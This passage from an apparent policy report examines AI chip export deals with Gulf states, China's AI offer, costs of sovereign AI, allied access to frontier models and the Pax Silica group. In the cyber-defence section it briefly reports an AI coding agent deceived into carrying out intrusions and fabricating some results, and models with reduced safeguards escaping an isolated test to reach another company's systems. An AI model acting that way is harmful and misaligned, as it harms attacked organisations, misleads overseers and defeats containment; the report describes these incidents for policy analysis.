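| Chips allowed | 35,000 for G42 (November 2025); no licence for approved users (July 2026) | 35,000 for Humain (November 2025) | 300,000 through 2028 |
| Announced investment or trade | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Nearly $1 trillion | At least $1.2 trillion |
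| Main conditions | Security rules; funding for US data centres; G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply | Security and reporting rules | Limits on physical and remote access; checks on customers |
| Progress by late 2026 | First chips delivered; main site under construction | AMD systems running; larger Nvidia order planned | Deal announced on 23 November |

Publicly announced amounts are much larger than approved ones. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported, citing sources, that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, starting in 2025. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned such a figure at the time. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).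 Earlier on the day of the approval, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), so the approval covered about 6 percent of its plan.

The UAE's terms improved greatly in July 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. Everyone else in the UAE still needs them, including most state-owned companies. Morgan Lewis expected this arrangement to become the template for other partners, but four months later Qatar got a quota instead.

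#### Who uses the chips

Much of the hardware in these deals serves American companies. The Emirati agreement centres on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, G42 will build the campus, and the US and UAE governments will jointly regulate access to its compute, which they have reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The first large cluster there is Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the cluster's user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

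Qatar and Saudi Arabia have similar arrangements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal for 300,000 chips. Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate, and Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have up to 100,000. In October 2026 Saudi Arabia's Humain announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, but The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts of it is for an unnamed American customer.

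The host countries earn rent, gain experience and get some compute of their own. A Gulf government that turned its largest cluster over to its own ministries would break its agreement and risk losing the next delivery.

#### Money

The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, in the White House's words. This condition is unusual for an export because the buyer also pays for the seller's domestic capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the same exchange, with a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

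The trillion-dollar totals deserve less weight than a commitment to match particular data centres, which is easier to check. Qatar's total is more than five times its annual economic output. According to the Federal Register rule, the UAE has over $1 trillion of foreign direct investment in the United States, but official American statistics recorded about $35 billion at the end of 2023. The larger figure presumably includes promises, some of which may cover investments that Gulf funds would have made anyway.

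#### Ties with China

G42 made the clearest concession. It had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. By early 2024 it had reportedly sold the shares and was removing the equipment, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This looks like real influence, because G42 had chosen the Huawei equipment and had to pay to replace it. Humain's chief executive has said that his company won't buy from Huawei either, but that is an easier promise for a company founded in 2025.

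The concession was limited, and here too it came from a company rather than a government. G42's break with Chinese suppliers covered hardware and shareholdings but not open weights, since its K2-Think model is built on Qwen. The Emirati government did not break with Beijing. Its air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024, and Winter-Levy had listed an end to such exercises among the possible demands.

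Washington has now gone further and asked G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, when their July 2026 approval expires automatically unless the department gives further notice. Otherwise they must apply again. The rule doesn't define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis points out. A new headquarters might be enough, or it might take American ownership. If G42 does legally become American, the UAE's leading AI company will answer directly to Washington, and the UAE's Sovereign AI Cloud will seem even less independent of the US.

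Critics fear that Chinese companies could rent the UAE's computing power, according to the Italian newspaper article *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). The November rule on remote access is meant to stop such rentals, and the July approvals don't exempt anyone from the bureau's restrictions on particular users and uses. Whether the rules work will depend on inspections inside data centres, which outsiders can't easily check.

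#### What Washington was paying for

The July rule also shows that AI is hard to separate from the rest of an alliance. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the rule also eased exports of military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. The department's reasons for the rule included the UAE's help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign of 2026. On this account, the UAE earned better access to chips through military cooperation that it had strong reasons of its own to provide, so the access was closer to a reward for an ally than a way to influence a dependent customer.

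Winter-Levy predicted in 2024 that Trump might not bargain very hard in the Gulf because of his personal ties there. He also thought that chips might help secure diplomatic relations between Saudi Arabia and Israel. The department approved chips for Humain in November 2025 without such relations in place. His prediction of soft bargaining looks about right on foreign policy, but less so on money and security rules.

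#### What has arrived

Deliveries are behind the announcements. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to go live in 2026. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* cites an Emirati statement that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 23 November. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. That would be nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now and about 25 times as many as Huawei's Horinger site has.

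In Saudi Arabia, systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, are serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain's October plan covers about 27,000 Nvidia chips, less than 5 percent of the 600,000 the company talked about a year earlier. Installation was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

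Politics in Washington could cause further delays. Hancock reports that Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 encouraged members of Congress to push for new chip controls in the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the Gulf contracts rest on agreements between governments and should survive. Winter-Levy also expected Nvidia to honour them, but to announce fewer new ones.

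### China's offer

China's offer has four main parts, and buyers can take them separately.

Open weights are the most successful part of China's AI exports. A government can download Qwen or Kimi without negotiating, promising investment or submitting to inspections, and most users pay only to run the model. China gains customers for its companies' other services, engineers who know its tools, and some goodwill, but it can bargain only over access to later versions.

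Hardware is the weakest part of China's offer. Winter-Levy noted in 2024 that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It was offering only a few thousand of its older chips and had not completed any deals. Huawei's output has grown since, but it still makes a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Framework, the US Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law. A buyer that depends on American suppliers for other things has to take the warning seriously, even if the legal argument is doubtful.

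Financing matters most in poor countries. In 2019 Kenya agreed a concessional package worth about $173 million with Huawei for a data centre and other systems at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. The loan made the project possible and determined who would build it. Such contracts don't usually mention foreign policy, but a borrower that needs to renegotiate its debts has a reason to avoid offending the lender.

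The World AI Cooperation Organization is the diplomatic part of China's offer. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted it a year later. China presents it as a way for developing countries to share in AI and help write the rules. Membership could appeal to governments that the Diffusion Framework had put in a lower tier, but the organisation can't supply compute that China doesn't have.

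The American and Chinese offers have different strengths, so many buyers combine them. Saudi Arabia was doing so before its American chip deal. Winter-Levy reports joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and a $400 million investment in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Combining American chips with Chinese model weights gives a buyer some protection against both suppliers, but less against the chip supplier.

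### What the EU, India and Kenya obtained

The Gulf states are unusual buyers because they have small populations, cheap energy and enormous investment funds. Most importing states have less to offer.

| Buyer | What it has obtained | What is still foreign |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public supercomputers, its own open-weight models, strong rules on data | Most AI chips and cloud services, the best models |
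| India | Cheap public compute, home-trained models, large foreign investments | Chips, the biggest clouds, most popular chatbots |
| Kenya | A Huawei-built data centre, plans for an American cloud region, local applications | Chips, clouds, most base models and much of the finance |

#### The European Union

The EU has come closest to a complete alternative. It has public supercomputers that start-ups can use, and France's Mistral builds its own models. The EU also plans a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

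Nearly all the AI chips used in Europe are American. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. American companies also have roughly 70 percent of Europe's cloud market.

In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with Washington's. The United States capped most tariffs on European goods at 15 percent. The promise to buy chips isn't much of a concession, because Europe had no other large supplier and needed the chips for its own plans. The promise on security rules could be a bigger concession, since it may limit whom European companies can serve. The United States obtained both mainly by threatening tariffs on cars and medicines rather than by threatening to restrict access to AI, so AI was again part of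 a larger bargain.

#### India

India has used public money to make imported chips cheap to rent. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, had collected around 38,000 chips by late 2025. Approved researchers and start-ups can rent them for less than a dollar an hour. The start-up Sarvam AI received time on 4,096 Nvidia chips and in February 2026 presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

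India's main bargaining strength is the number of its users. OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in November 2025, and Google gave its paid service free to customers of the phone company Jio. In late 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together promised to invest well over $50 billion in India, though Amazon's share covers much more than AI. The Indian government made few visible concessions in return.

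By offering free access, the companies also gain users, who may later pay, and in some cases data for improving their models. If Indian businesses and schools get used to a free American service, India's dependence will grow, and Lee's prediction about people as "data points" will look more plausible. India can fall back on Sarvam's models for translation and public services, but not for the hardest research or cyber defence.

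#### Kenya

Kenya has less money and fewer users, but it has geothermal power and both American and Chinese suppliers. It already had the Huawei data centre at Konza when Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment in May 2024. They planned for G42 to build a data centre powered by Kenyan geothermal energy and for Microsoft to run a cloud region there. Kenya would provide land, electricity and customers, and would get American cloud services from an Emirati-built facility with American-designed chips.

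A data centre on Kenyan soil would reduce delays and let the government keep sensitive records in the country, but it wouldn't protect Kenya from an American order to Microsoft. The Konza centre offers some protection against such an order, but it probably doesn't have enough modern chips to replace an AI cloud.

Kenyans have had more control over applications. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that texts advice to pregnant women and new mothers, adapted Meta's Llama to Swahili and published the adapted model. Using a foreign base model for this work creates only modest dependence, because answering questions about pregnancy in Swahili doesn't require the newest model, and local data and nurses matter more.

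### The price of a fallback

CNAS's index lists 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects, ranging from small language models to national clouds. A project's cost is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. The cost estimates below are rough, and most leave out staff, buildings and electricity.

The cheapest useful step is to run a published model on local machines. Take Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters:

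1. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory.
2. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, so one server can hold the model and the work in progress. It costs roughly half a million dollars.
3. Suppose that the server produces 5,000 tokens a second when busy, and that 100,000 officials each use 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. They need about 69,000 tokens a second between them, or 14 servers.
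4. The servers therefore cost about $7 million, or $70 for each official.

An average agent request on OpenRouter used 86,200 tokens in October 2026. Ten such requests a day would multiply each official's token count by 43. The cost would also rise, but by less, because many of those tokens are text the model rereads, which is cheaper to process.

Adapting a model to local languages mostly requires data and skilled people. In 2023, Singapore set aside S$70 million (about $52 million) for the programme behind SEA-LION.

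A common rule of thumb is that training a model from scratch takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. An H100-class chip running at 35 percent of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training run would therefore take about 5 million chip-hours and cost about $12.5 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Failed experiments and salaries could easily make the total cost several times higher.

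Frontier models are far more expensive. By outside estimates, training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 80 times as many as Apertus, and newer models have needed more. At the same cost per operation, Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier would also need its own large data centres. One the size of Stargate UAE would cost $37.9 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than a quarter of Kenya's annual economic output. The budget for India's entire AI mission would cover about 3 percent of that, and the EU's gigafactory fund would cover less than two-thirds.

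| Remedy | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Run a large open-weight model for 100,000 officials | $7 million for servers | Sudden loss of a closed model in routine work |
| Adapt models to local languages | Tens of millions of dollars | Poor service in languages that foreign companies neglect |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model | $12.5 million for the final run | An end to suitable foreign open weights |
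| Match a frontier model of mid-2025 | $1 billion for the final run | Loss of access to models at that level |
| Build a 1-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | Loss of foreign computing services |

None of these steps removes the need for foreign chips, and a state that builds the largest data centre will need the most replacement chips. The first two rows offer most governments the best value, because a tested fallback on a few racks of servers would cover the first weeks after a cut-off, when Clayton and colleagues' formula most understates the damage. Training a national model makes more sense where existing models handle the language badly or the government can't accept a foreign model's training data. A country that mainly wants protection from attackers with the newest AI would get little from the cheaper remedies and would have to negotiate for access to frontier models.

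## Alliances: sharing AI with security partners

Allies have a stronger claim on American AI than other buyers, because the United States expects to fight alongside them. They have received battlefield software, shared military models and early access to unreleased systems for testing. But few have a firm promise that this will continue, and they have access to the most capable cyber models only as long as both Anthropic and the US government agree.

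### The exporter's dilemma

Armed forces that fight together need to work at similar speeds. If American officers can use AI to turn drone footage into a list of targets in minutes but their allies need hours, the Americans must either wait or act alone. Allies also share computer networks and secrets, so an ally with poor defences endangers the United States too. A spy who wants an American document may find it easier to steal it from the least protected ally that has a copy.

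Each additional state that holds a model adds risk. A spy may steal it, an official may misuse it, or a local company may learn enough from it to compete. Suppose every state with a copy of a model's weights has a 2 percent chance each year of having it stolen, and that these risks are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one holder, 18 percent for ten and 40 percent for 25. The military benefit probably grows more slowly, since a few allies provide most of the troops, bases and intelligence. This favours sharing with only a few allies, but the states left out are still connected to the shared networks.

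The exporter can reduce the risk of theft by offering the model only as a service, but it can then easily cut off an ally's access. In general, forms of sharing that are safer for the exporter are less reliable for the ally.

The United States faced both sides of this problem with the atomic bomb. British scientists joined the American bomb project during the Second World War, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress, which did not yet know about Fuchs, ended the sharing of nuclear weapons information even with Britain. Britain might have built its own bomb anyway, but Congress's decision removed the main reason not to. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958.

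### What allies have received

#### NATO and Maven

NATO's operational command uses the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and written reports on one map, and helps staff find targets and plan operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how an American army corps used Maven. The corps estimated that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

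NATO's procurement agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO had set out what it needed. NATO and Palantir did not disclose the price. The US government could order Palantir to stop supporting the system, regardless of the contract's terms. However, such an order would hurt the United States too, because an American general always commands NATO's operations and American forces rely on the same headquarters.

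Some governments worry more about being spied on through foreign AI than about losing access to it. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported on an internal army assessment that advised against using Palantir's software, partly because the army could not rule out American access to its data. Palantir disputes the magazine's account.

#### AUKUS

AUKUS, the defence pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers AI and other advanced technologies. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries used a mixed group of drones to detect and track military targets. They retrained the AI models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models with one another. Their defence ministers later announced plans to use common algorithms on patrol aircraft to process data from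 buoys that listen for submarines.

These are small, specialised models rather than frontier ones. Each country keeps the copies it has received, though a model that recognises enemy vehicles needs new data whenever the enemy changes its equipment.

Congress made an exemption from American arms-export licences conditional on Australia and Britain having comparable controls. Australia created new criminal offences for passing controlled military technology to foreigners, with exceptions for the United States and Britain, and the exemption took effect in September 2024. It covers approved users and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies, which the State Department can lengthen. Australia changed its law to obtain technology, so this case is better evidence of an exporter's influence than most of the Gulf deals. But Australia wanted the whole AUKUS pact, above all the submarines,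 and AI was a small part of it.

#### British tests before release

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after leading AI companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models. No British law requires the companies to take part, so they decide case by case. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. That November the institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1.

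Testing gives Britain early warning of what the models can do, and the companies get expert criticism in return. But the testers can't use the models for tasks such as defending hospitals. Britain could also easily lose its access. The June 2026 order, as written, made no exception for British government testers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, another order that month set up a regular process for the US government to review frontier models before release. If that process grows, companies may start asking the US government before they show a model to British testers.

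#### Mythos for cyber defence

Allies wanted Anthropic's Mythos more than any other frontier model and had the least control over it. The company reported that a preview version had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore restricted the model to selected defenders so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic chose those partners, but the June 2026 order overrode its choice. The European Union lost the access it had just obtained, and allied agencies waited longer than American institutions to get Mythos 5 back. Since November, cybersecurity organisations have been able to apply to Anthropic for the newer Mythos 5.2, but this gives allies no added protection against a second order.

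| Arrangement | Who decided | Main terms | How access could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven at NATO | NATO's procurement agency | Commercial contract | An American order to Palantir, or the end of the contract |
| AUKUS models | Three defence ministries | Approved users and strict export laws | New exclusions, though existing copies remain |
| British tests | Each AI company | Voluntary, for testing only | The company declines or Washington forbids it |
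| Mythos | Anthropic, within limits set by Washington | Selected defenders | At once, as in June 2026 |

#### Ukraine in March 2025

The United States has already withheld intelligence from a security partner to change that partner's policy. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, it suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence. The satellite company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government imagery service. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both.

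This is influence as defined at the start, because a dependent state changed its position within about a week. The episode doesn't show what the threat of losing software alone would achieve, since weapons deliveries had also stopped and Ukraine was at war. An ally at peace would have more time to look for a substitute, but a military that chooses targets with a foreign AI system could be in Ukraine's position once fighting starts.

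### Frontier AI and national cyber defence

In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, argued that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Their argument has five steps:

1. Attackers already use frontier models.
2. The same skills help defenders.
3. Attackers can get capable models whatever the rules are.
4. Allied defenders can lose theirs through another government's order.
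5. An ally may therefore have to face frontier-level attacks without frontier-level defences.

Their main evidence for the first step is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. It invented some of its results, so people had to check them.

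In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the best public models improved over eighteen months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect.

The evidence on defence is less direct. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and it was repaired before they exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved over $2 million per breach on average. But IBM's category includes many older tools, and organisations that buy them probably also spend more on other security measures.

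After Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite and someone repaired it, every user could install the repair, including those who had never had access to the agent. An ally therefore gets much of the benefit of frontier AI in widely used software without access to it. No foreign company is looking for flaws in software that only the ally uses, such as its tax system or the controls of its warships, so this is where it has most reason to want its own access.

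The third step is well supported. The Chinese group reached an American model through ordinary commercial accounts, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights. Events in June 2026 confirmed the fourth step. The conclusion still depends on how much worse the defender's next-best model is. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models on the browser flaws discussed earlier, but that test measured skill at attack rather than defence. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, deciding which repairs are most urgent and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

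They also concede that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions, so losing access to frontier AI is mostly a future danger. Even the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords. They conclude that a country with limited money would almost certainly get more protection today from improving basic security than from training a model.

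That comparison leaves out the choice most allies have, which is whether to pay for a foreign model. Access costs far less than training, so a government could buy it and still have money to improve its basic security. But a list of new flaws is of limited use to an agency that can't fix the ones it already knows about. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest this may be the immediate problem, because frontier systems are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Their argument seems right for well-run agencies with their own software to protect, but a ministry that still uses default passwords has more urgent problems.

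Sharing models with more partners would also create more places where an accident could happen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from what it thought was an isolated test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. An allied agency that wants to use a model to find serious flaws may need to reduce safeguards in a similar way, and would have to contain the model at least as well as its maker can.

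Producer governments have no easy rule to apply, because allied defenders need the same capabilities that make a model dangerous to export. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that would keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of essential services even when a government restricts access for everyone else. They also advise importing states to use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The US president had already given similar instructions to the national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum, directing them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control over their own systems.

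### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding members in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some lists of founders are longer because other governments came to the first summit. Asia Times reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing, Taiwan was a special guest, and India was left out.

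The United States needs its Pax Silica partners as much as they need its AI models. It chose Japan and South Korea for their advanced semiconductor industries, and China supplies 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths, which chips and magnets require (Fortune, 2025). Pax Silica is therefore partly an attempt by the United States to reduce its dependence on China.

The group grew quickly. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), and India joined later. By August the group had 25 members. Separately, 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement, which, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), favours policies for growth over strict regulation.

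#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) carries the US State Department's list of signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the same ten. On the day of the signing, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported only nine.

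The signatories agreed on two kinds of asset to protect. The first is sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how whose theft could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, on

- policies that favour innovation,
- the use of AI in important industries,
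- cooperation along the supply chain,
- safe harbours and secure supply hubs, and
- the security and resilience of AI.

None of this creates a specific legal duty. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that there are no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like obligations. Each government will decide later what to do.

The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not determine how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of Stargate UAE.

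Fifteen of the 25 members are not on the list, including the European Union and the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, isn't on it either. The ten that are on the list can't secure the chip supply chain without them. Washington may have invited only early members to the signing, which took place at a "Founders Retreat", so their absence doesn't mean that they refused.

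#### No guarantee of access

Pax Silica members have no right to frontier models. In the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, they say only that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while the June suspension was still keeping European agencies from using Mythos.

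The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes a State Department representative who saw no conflict between American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said at the signing event that Washington was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack. His reasoning is somewhat persuasive if attackers would also get the models, but it doesn't explain why an allied country's cyber agency should wait longer than an American company.

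Members may also face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports large protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### A breakthrough withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

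Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the US government had briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

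In this case, valuable knowledge passed from two companies to the US government, then to the British government, and finally, in outline, to everyone else, without anything being exported. Britain has long had one of the closest intelligence relationships with the United States, so its early briefing suggests that who learns of a breakthrough first depends on existing alliances. A government that has to rely on the public statement knows that a weakness exists but not which of its systems to repair first.

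Governments can obtain replacement encryption much more easily than they can learn the secret flaw in their old encryption. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and any country can use them without permission. A government that replaces all its old encryption doesn't need to know which part was faulty. However, replacement takes years in a large administration and can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

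Allies also have to trust Washington not to exploit what it knows in the meantime. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and in the 1990s it arranged for messages encrypted with the export edition of Lotus Notes to be easier for it to read. There is no public evidence that the NSA is exploiting the new findings. But Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect would apply to any state that understood a flaw in everyone's encryption before others did.

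The findings may not stay secret for long, since two companies independently found weaknesses within a short time. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, one of them could soon find some too. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both American companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent people from using their models to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

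### Do AI exports bind allies or rank them?

Helberg argues for Pax Silica on the grounds that countries with shared supply chains gain an interest in each other's economic security. A Japanese chip supplier, an Emirati data centre operator and an American AI company would all lose money if their governments split, and would presumably lobby to prevent it. Common military software also ties countries together, since officers who have trained on Maven can work together more easily.

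China's government disagrees with the declaration. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts higher costs, slower innovation and lost markets for their companies. It does not mention that China is drafting export controls on its own AI technology.

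The criticism from inside the alliance is harder to dismiss. *Pax Silica*, a paper from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes a divided Europe that has weakened its bargaining position by failing to agree on a semiconductor policy. When the Pax Silica group began, the EU and Canada were among its guests, while smaller states were full members. Such distinctions, like the country tiers in the Diffusion Framework, show governments how much Washington trusts them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that repeated coercion speeds up the search for alternatives.

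So far, governments given a low rank have more often sought a higher one than left. India joined after initially being excluded, and the EU went from guest to signatory in about six months. But joining is easy because it creates no binding obligations, and members continue to prepare alternatives. The European Commission had recently adopted a package of measures to promote Europe's technological sovereignty, and it presented its signature as a contribution to that goal. Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration although developers in both countries have built national models on China's Qwen.

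Most of the founders were close American partners long before Pax Silica existed, so their membership shows mainly that alliances affect who gets AI. Countries with more room to choose would be a better test of whether AI also strengthens alliances. India is probably the best case, because it is not a treaty ally of the United States, buys weapons from Russia and has its own AI companies. If India began to refuse Chinese models or coordinate its export controls with Washington mainly to keep access to American AI, that would be good evidence for Helberg's view.

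A written guarantee would give allies more reason to rely on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies if access ends. The reported terms of the San Francisco Declaration include none of these, though its proposed working group on security and resilience would be an obvious place to negotiate them.

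## Tests and surveys: whether imported AI carries influence

Chinese and American models answer some political questions differently, especially questions about China. The evidence that these differences change users' opinions is much weaker. In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views shifted those views by about one percentage point. Surveys suggest that many people would like AI from closer to home, but some who distrust American chatbots use them anyway.

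Many people in Washington believe that exporting AI also exports values. Some hope American models will spread American values, and others fear Chinese models will spread Beijing's. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on protecting "American values". According to the newsletter Lingua Sinica, the plan directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. A year later, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) described officials' fear that wide use of Chinese models could gradually bring American society closer to Beijing's worldview.

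This would differ from the influence in the chain of claims because it doesn't require dependence. A user with ten good alternatives could still absorb the views in a model's answers, and the supplier wouldn't have to threaten anyone.

### Questions about China

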